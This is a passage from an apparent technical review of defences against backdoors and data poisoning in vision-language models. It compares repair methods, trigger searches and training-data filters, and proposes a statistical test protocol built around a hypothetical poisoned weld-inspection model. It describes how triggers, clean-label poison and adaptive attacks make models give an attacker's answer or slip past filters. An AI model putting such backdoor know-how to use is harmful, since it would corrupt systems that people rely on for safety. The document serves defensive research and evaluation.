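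The defender compares the model's internal activity on pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons that react most to it. The defender then fine-tunes only these few neurons for 200 steps on the same 64 clean pictures. This trains them to respond alike to both versions of a picture, while a second loss term keeps the similarity between each clean picture and its text where it was.

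The search steps used 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, and the whole procedure took about two hours on one graphics card. Sun and colleagues report that ASR fell by an average of 97.87 points and clean accuracy by 3.07 points. Those figures match their BadCLIP result on ImageNet alone, where ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. Averaged over all six attacks on ImageNet, ASR fell by 89.88 points and clean accuracy by about 2.6.

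The repair depends on the first step, identifying the attack's target. When the method was given the wrong target, "bee", the ASR after repair was still 78.88%. A near miss is less serious, since "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gave 0.97%. An operator whose only labels are "defect" and "no defect" could try both.

The InverTune paper also reports tests against attackers who knew how the defence works. One attacker made the trigger harder to reconstruct, so the reconstructed trigger produced the target only 63.5% of the time. The repair still brought the attack success rate close to zero.

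The table compares the four methods on BadCLIP and ImageNet. Neural Antidote's figures are for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the others are for one with a ViT-B/32 encoder.

| Method | What it trains | Clean data | ASR before and after (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Whole model | 250,000 image-text pairs | 95.0 / 18.2 | 59.9 / 54.7 |
| RVPT | Vectors added to the image encoder | 16 labelled images per class | 99.8 / 2.8 | 61.3 / 61.8 |
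| Neural Antidote | A text prompt for each class | Labelled images of each class | 98.8 / 0.5 | 58.7 / 59.2 |
| InverTune | Selected neurons | 50,000 images | 99.2 / 0.2 | 61.0 / 54.8 |

RVPT and Neural Antidote have an advantage in the accuracy column because they learn the ImageNet classes from labelled examples while repairing the model, whereas PAR is meant to restore a general-purpose CLIP. The ASRs were measured by each method's own developers, and researchers with competing methods don't always reproduce such results. Using the same type of encoder, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 76.4% after PAR, compared with the 18.2% its developers had measured.

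### Checking a model before using it

Searching for triggers can also test whether a model is poisoned. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches prompt-tuned CLIP models for triggers using images unrelated to the task. This would suit a customer of the dishonest prompt-tuning company that Bai and colleagues described, who may have few images available. Unrelated images can work because the attacker usually wants the trigger to work on any image, and Bai and colleagues' trigger also worked on other datasets.

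False alarms are a difficulty because a determined search can find a pattern that misleads even a clean model. InverTune's results suggest that the search turns out quite differently on backdoored and clean models. On six backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers produced the target between 75.6% and 90.8% of the time. When Sun and colleagues ran the search on a clean CLIP model, it settled on a different "target" in different runs, and the two triggers they reconstructed worked 0.06% and 0.17% of the time. Repairing the clean model anyway reduced its accuracy by less than one point. However, a test on one clean model can't establish a false-alarm rate.

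Weak backdoors are harder to find. With about 50 poisoned samples in 500,000, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 1.3% and InverTune couldn't identify the target. Missing a backdoor that hardly works does little harm at first, but it might matter if the owner later trained the model on more poisoned data.

### Blocking the trigger while the model answers

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* presents CleanSight, a defence for generative VLMs. It reduces a trigger's influence on the answer by removing suspicious attention to the image while the model is in use, without repairing the weights. Its developers tested it on backdoors planted by fine-tuning LLaVA on task data, which is closer to the weld example than any of the CLIP experiments are. But a backdoor learned from the 1,500 poisoned samples in the main experiments may disturb the model's attention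 more than one learned from 20.

A false alarm from this kind of defence could produce the error the attacker wanted. If the defence treated the model's attention to a hairline crack as the effect of a trigger, as BYE might, and removed that attention, the model might answer "no defect". BYE's failures also suggest that a trigger spread over the whole picture could be hard to recognise from attention alone.

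### When task fine-tuning planted the backdoor

The CLIP repairs should partly carry over to a backdoor planted during the owner's fine-tuning, because Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all created most of their backdoored models by fine-tuning OpenAI's public CLIP on data that included poisoned pairs. But their fine-tuning sets were large and general, with 400,000 to 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 to 2,000 were poisoned.

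The owner can usually take the simpler route of going back to the model they started from, if it is trustworthy, and training it again on the clean photographs, as after filtering. The repair studies don't compare their methods with this restart because they assume that the defender has only the backdoored model. Repair makes most sense when the poisoned training also taught the model something valuable that the clean examples are too few to teach again.

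There is less evidence for generative VLMs. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 95.12% of the captions for triggered pictures named the attacker's target. This backdoor clearly worked without CLIP's text encoder, although Singh and colleagues say that CLIP backdoors have no effect without it, which may be true of their attacks. RVPT reduced the 95.12% to zero, but the captions also got worse. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, fell from 6.22 to 4.51. A model that never had a backdoor scored 7.65.

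That backdoor was in the image encoder. If fine-tuning with LoRA had put a backdoor in the language model, RVPT could have helped only by stopping the encoder from passing on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the clean examples are poisoned too

Singh and colleagues added 50 poisoned images (0.02%) to their 250,000 clean pairs. PAR then reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when all the pairs were clean. That is still a large improvement, but PAR had 5,000 clean pairs for each poisoned image.

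A method that uses 16 images per class has no such protection, because one poisoned image is 6% of its class. RVPT's classification loss preserves any feature that helps predict the labels, and a marked crack labelled "no defect" would make the mark such a feature. InverTune's last step could have a similar problem. If one of the 64 pictures had the trigger and the attacker's label, the term that preserves the match between pictures and texts would also preserve the backdoor's match. These are predictions from how the losses work, not experimental results.

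The operator should therefore not pick the "clean" examples from the contractor's photographs. If 20 of the 500 photographs labelled "no defect" were the marked cracks, a random sample of 16 from those 500 would include at least one nearly half the time.

### Poison without a trigger

All the attacks in these repair experiments used a trigger, and the search methods depend on there being one. InverTune looks for a single pattern that makes the model give the same answer for pictures of every kind. *Shadowcast* changes how the model describes one kind of ordinary picture without creating such a pattern, so a search could find nothing even if the model describes every cracked weld as sound.

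However, ordinary training on clean data is more likely to work here than against a backdoor, because correctly labelled photographs of cracked welds contradict the poisoned ones. An ordinary accuracy test can also reveal the problem if it includes the concept the attacker chose. The weld operator would certainly test cracked welds, but someone fine-tuning a general assistant might never think to test how it describes one particular politician.

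## How should robustness be measured on a small dataset?

Suppose the plant operator runs TraceGuard on 500 weld photographs, expecting the published averages of 98.4% poison recall and a 5.4% clean false-positive rate. At those rates, if 5 of the photographs are poisoned, the filter removes about 5 poisoned photographs and 27 clean ones. Its precision, the share of removed photographs that are poisoned, is only about 16%. If 50 are poisoned, it removes about 49 of them and 24 clean ones, and its precision is 67%.

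(The rates serve only as an illustration and could be very different for weld photographs.)

With r for the poison rate, R for recall and F for the clean false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rR}{rR+(1-r)F}$$

At these values of R and F, poison makes up half of the removed samples only when the poison rate is about 5%. In a clean set, precision is always zero.

The real tests include a similar case. All of TraceGuard's published recall figures for the MP-Nav attack are multiples of 5%, which suggests the attack used about 20 poisoned samples. If so, the filter removed about 170 of roughly 3,500 samples to catch those 20, a precision of about 12%. Losing about 150 clean samples may be acceptable if it stops the attack.

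Precision measured at one poison rate doesn't apply at another. Liu and colleagues tested TCAP on a regular-wave trigger, and its precision fell from 98.8% to 81.2% when they cut the poison rate from 10% to 5%. Having fewer poisoned samples explains little of the drop. If the false-positive rate on clean samples had stayed the same, precision would still have been about 98%, but their figures imply that this rate rose from 0.1% to 1.0%.

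### What finding five out of five proves

A filter that removes all 5 poisoned photographs has a recall of 100% on that set, but a worse filter could do the same by luck. If it catches each poisoned photograph with probability R, it catches all n of them with probability Rⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of R at which this probability is 5%:

$$R_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 5, the bound is only 55%. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR) when no attack succeeds in n trials.

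| Trials, all with the result the defender wants | Lower bound on recall | Upper bound on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

If only 30 of the operator's 200 test photographs show cracks, the attack can be tested on just those 30. Even if a defence stops every attempt, the upper bound on the attack's true success rate is still about 10%.

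The bounds also assume that the trials are independent. Ten photographs of one weld, taken seconds apart, provide little more information than one. Poisoned samples in the same training set may not be independent either, because a filter can catch or miss them as a group. In Li and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison with one encoder and 1% of it with another. For a filter like this, finding 5 out of 5 may be closer to one success than to five, and one success in one trial gives a lower bound of 5%. Poisoning many sets independently and counting those in which the filter stops the attack gives a better estimate.

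### Test photographs, training runs and choices of poison

Testing on more photographs shows more precisely how one trained model behaves. It does not show how a second model would behave if trained on the same files with a different random seed, which can change the order of the samples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. It also does not show what would have happened if the attacker had put the mark on 5 other welds.

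Results can vary a lot between training runs. Li and colleagues trained three models on unfiltered data poisoned by the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, and the ASR averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With only three runs, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way, here from about 3% to 65%. When they removed samples at random, the average was 28.4% and the standard deviation 22.4 points, so three runs are too few to tell whether random removal weakened the attack. The three TraceGuard runs varied much less, with an average of 1.6% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

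A single result can be misleading, as TraceGuard's results against the TokenSwap attack show. In the main comparison, TraceGuard left an ASR of 39.2% and lowered clean performance by 9.7 points. In a follow-up test with one training seed, it left an ASR of 6.3% and raised clean performance from 55.0% to 93.9%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

TCAP's results on the regular wave are similarly hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues' figures imply clean false-positive rates of 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.04% and 1.9% at poison rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Each case had thousands of clean samples, so sampling error can't explain a tenfold change. But with only one result for each poison rate, we can't separate the effect of the rate from variation between runs.

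All three kinds of variation fit into one formula. If a researcher creates m poisoned versions of a training set, trains s models on each and tests every model on n different inputs, the standard error of the average ASR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{poison}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{ms}+\frac{p(1-p)}{msn}}$$

where p is the true ASR. The two σ's are the standard deviations that come from changing the poisoned samples and the training seed.

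In an invented example, σ_poison is 15 points, σ_train is 10 points and p is 50%. Testing one model on 10,000 inputs gives a standard error of 18 points. Training 15 models, each on a set with different poisoned photographs, and testing each on 100 inputs reduces it to 4.8 points.

Jian and Yang found that some poisoned photographs make a much stronger attack than others. The choice of photographs probably matters most when there are few of them. If their strengths vary independently, the average strength of 5 photographs varies about three times as much from one choice to the next as the average of 50.

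Researchers should also publish the result of every run. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time in two models out of five and never in the other three, the median ASR is zero, even though the attacker has a 40% chance of getting a working backdoor. Souly and colleagues plot every run in their figures and highlight the medians.

### Why five samples make a poor cluster

BYE and TCAP, the two filters that inspect a fine-tuned model's attention, fit bell curves to find a separate group of poisoned samples. The group gets harder to find as it shrinks, even if each poisoned sample still looks just as unusual.

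Suppose that some measurement follows a bell curve for clean photographs and another of the same width for poisoned ones, with their centres d standard deviations apart. A mixture model assigns a photograph to the more probable group. If r is the poison rate, the boundary lies

$$\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$$

standard deviations from the clean centre. As poison becomes rarer, the boundary moves towards the poisoned group, because an unusual photograph is more likely to be a clean one from the edge of the clean curve.

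With d = 3 and 50 poisoned photographs among 500, the boundary is at 2.23 and the model catches 78% of the poison, or about 39 photographs. With 5 poisoned photographs, the boundary is at 3.03 and the model catches 49%, which is two or three photographs. This calculation assumes that the model's two curves are exactly right.

In practice, the filter has to estimate the poisoned curve from those 5 photographs. Even if all 5 were correctly identified, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. That range is wide enough to change which layers BYE uses. In the earlier example, a layer scored 2.4, above BYE's cut-off of 2. If the poisoned group's standard deviation of 0.4 came from 5 samples, the score based on the true value could be from about 1.0 to 3.1.

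Rong and colleagues also tried k-means, a simpler method that splits the samples into two groups to minimise the squared distances within each group. With a tenth of the samples poisoned, it worked about as well as the mixture model. They expect the mixture model to work better at low poison rates, but they didn't test this.

K-means would have trouble isolating 5 poisoned samples among 495 clean ones. If the poisoned samples lay six standard deviations from the centre of the clean ones, separating them would reduce the total squared distance by about 178, while cutting the clean group in half would reduce it by about 315. K-means would therefore split the clean samples and put the poisoned ones in with one half. With 50 poisoned samples at the same distance, separating them would reduce the total by 1,620, and k-means would find them easily.

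Liu and colleagues let TCAP fit up to five curves to each attention head because sparse poison can hide the second peak. When they limited it to two, its F1 score on the faint second image fell from 95–99% to 49–66%, depending on the model, even with 10% poison. In a set of 500, though, an extra curve can also fit a handful of odd but harmless photographs.

TraceGuard compares each sample with its 10 nearest neighbours rather than fitting bell curves. If there are only 5 poisoned samples, at least 6 of each poisoned sample's neighbours must be clean. That should help when poisoned samples would otherwise go undetected because they resemble one another, but it could weaken any signal that depends on their being close together.

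### Losing the photographs that matter most

The 27 clean photographs that a filter removes are unlikely to be a random selection. Filters flag unusual samples, and in a small task set an unusual sample may be the only example of a rare case.

Suppose that 10 of the operator's 500 photographs show an uncommon type of crack and the filter removes 4 of them. The model then has 6 examples of that crack to learn from. A set of 50,000 photographs with the same proportions would have 600 examples left after the same percentage loss.

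Li and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern in poison-free data. In a set of captioned web images, TraceGuard removed 5.0% of all samples, but 43.5% of those that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six measurements. The pattern didn't appear in one set of COCO images, where TraceGuard removed just 2.8% of such samples.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage. If the uncommon crack makes up 5% of the test photographs and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. Ten such photographs are too few to measure the loss, because 8 correct answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. The operator would need to collect extra test photographs of rare defects.

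### A test protocol

A useful test varies the number of clean samples and the number of poisoned ones separately, as Souly and colleagues did for text models. For the weld task, a researcher could use 500 and 5,000 clean photographs, and add 0, 5, 20 or 50 poisoned ones to each set. The researcher should report whether the larger set gets more training updates, and should also keep the number of ordinary counterexamples fixed. Souly and colleagues always matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned samples, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

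For each poisoned set, the researcher trains a model on four versions of the data:

- the whole set, with no filtering
- the samples that the filter keeps
- the set after removing as many samples at random as the filter removed
- the set after removing exactly the known poisoned samples

Comparing a filter with random removal shows whether the filter's choice of samples matters or whether training on less data has the same effect. The random baseline has to remove as many samples as the filter does. Liu et al. and Rong et al. both randomly removed a fixed 20% of the samples, but BYE removed less than 10% of the science questions in its own LLaVA test and most of them in TCAP's test on LLaVA-NeXT.

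Removing all the known poison gives the best result a filter could achieve. In Li and colleagues' test of BadCLIP++, this left an average ASR of 5.6%, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard. A model trained without poison therefore sometimes gives the attacker's answer too, so the 4.2% is not evidence of a remaining backdoor. An ASR should be reported with this baseline. If a clean model misses 8% of cracked welds that have the mark, a defended model that misses 10% has at most a small backdoor effect.

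Testing the unfiltered model shows whether the attack worked, since five poisoned photographs will often fail to plant a backdoor. BYE and TCAP depend on what that model has learned, so researchers should report each defence's recall alongside the unfiltered model's ASR for every run.

Running a filter on the poison-free sets shows how many clean samples it removes. Training on the remaining samples then shows how much model performance an honest customer would lose because of the filter.

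Each combination needs repeats, each with newly chosen poisoned photographs and a new training seed. Ten repeats of this design require 300 training runs, because the poison-free sets need only three versions. With three passes over the data, the models would process about 2.5 million samples in total, roughly as many as in 25 of Souly and colleagues' largest fine-tuning runs. If the filter stops the attack in all ten repeats of a combination, the lower bound on its chance of stopping the next attack is 74%. Raising that bound to 90% would take 29 repeats with no failures.

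The test should also cover marks that resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high in their fine-tuning experiments, so similar triggers rarely activated the backdoors. For welds, the test could include scratches, chalk lines and marks of another shape. A model that passes cracked welds marked with an ordinary chalk line is dangerous even without an attacker. After a defence is applied, the same test can reveal a model that ignores the exact trigger but still responds to a slightly larger mark.

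The test should include both clean-label and adaptive attacks, and the adaptive attacks need more repeats than usual. In one of Li and colleagues' adaptations of Text-Guided Backdoor, the poisoned samples used eight different wordings. The average ASR rose from 11.5% before filtering to 28.8% after it, but the standard deviations over three runs were 8.7 and 20.3 points, so the increase could easily be chance. Running the same seeds with and without the filter and comparing the results in pairs may reduce this noise.

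Nobody should choose a filter's settings by checking which test samples are poisoned. Rong and colleagues justified BYE's layer cut-off by comparing F1 scores on labelled poison, and the scores for the chosen cut-off are identical to their main result for LLaVA on the science questions. This made little difference, because a range of cut-offs worked about as well. Liu and colleagues also used F1 scores on labelled poison to justify the number of attention heads in TCAP.

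If a researcher chooses a filter's settings using the same 5 poisoned samples used to report its results, a poor filter could get a perfect score. Suppose the researcher tries ten settings that each have a true recall of 60% and make unrelated mistakes. There is a 55% chance that at least one of them finds all 5 samples. The researcher should instead choose the settings using some attacks and datasets, and report the results on others.

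### What current papers report

The table compares this protocol with the evaluations of three filters and with Souly and colleagues' study of attacks. A dash means the check applies only to defences.

| | TraceGuard | TCAP | BYE | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | VLMs, mostly | Generative VLMs | Generative VLMs | Text models |
| Training samples | 512 to 591,753 | 6,218 to 10,000 | 6,218 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 in fine-tuning |
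| Clean size and poison count varied separately | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filter run on poison-free data | Yes | No | No | – |
| Random removal | Equal size, for some attacks | Fixed 20% | Fixed 20% | – |
| All known poison removed | For some attacks | No | No | – |
| Repeated training | Three seeds in some tests | One result per setting | One result per setting | Five runs per setting in the main fine-tuning tests |
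| Near-trigger behaviour | No | No | No | Yes |
| Performance on rare classes | No | No | No | No |
| Clean-label attacks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adaptive attacks | Yes | No | Several patches per image | – |

TraceGuard has the broadest evaluation, but it rarely combines its checks on the same attack. Li and colleagues repeated the random-removal test with three seeds for BadCLIP, BadCLIP++ and Text-Guided Backdoor, none of which targets a generative VLM. They ran the removal controls once for Shadowcast and MP-Nav, the clean-label attacks closest to the operator's problem.
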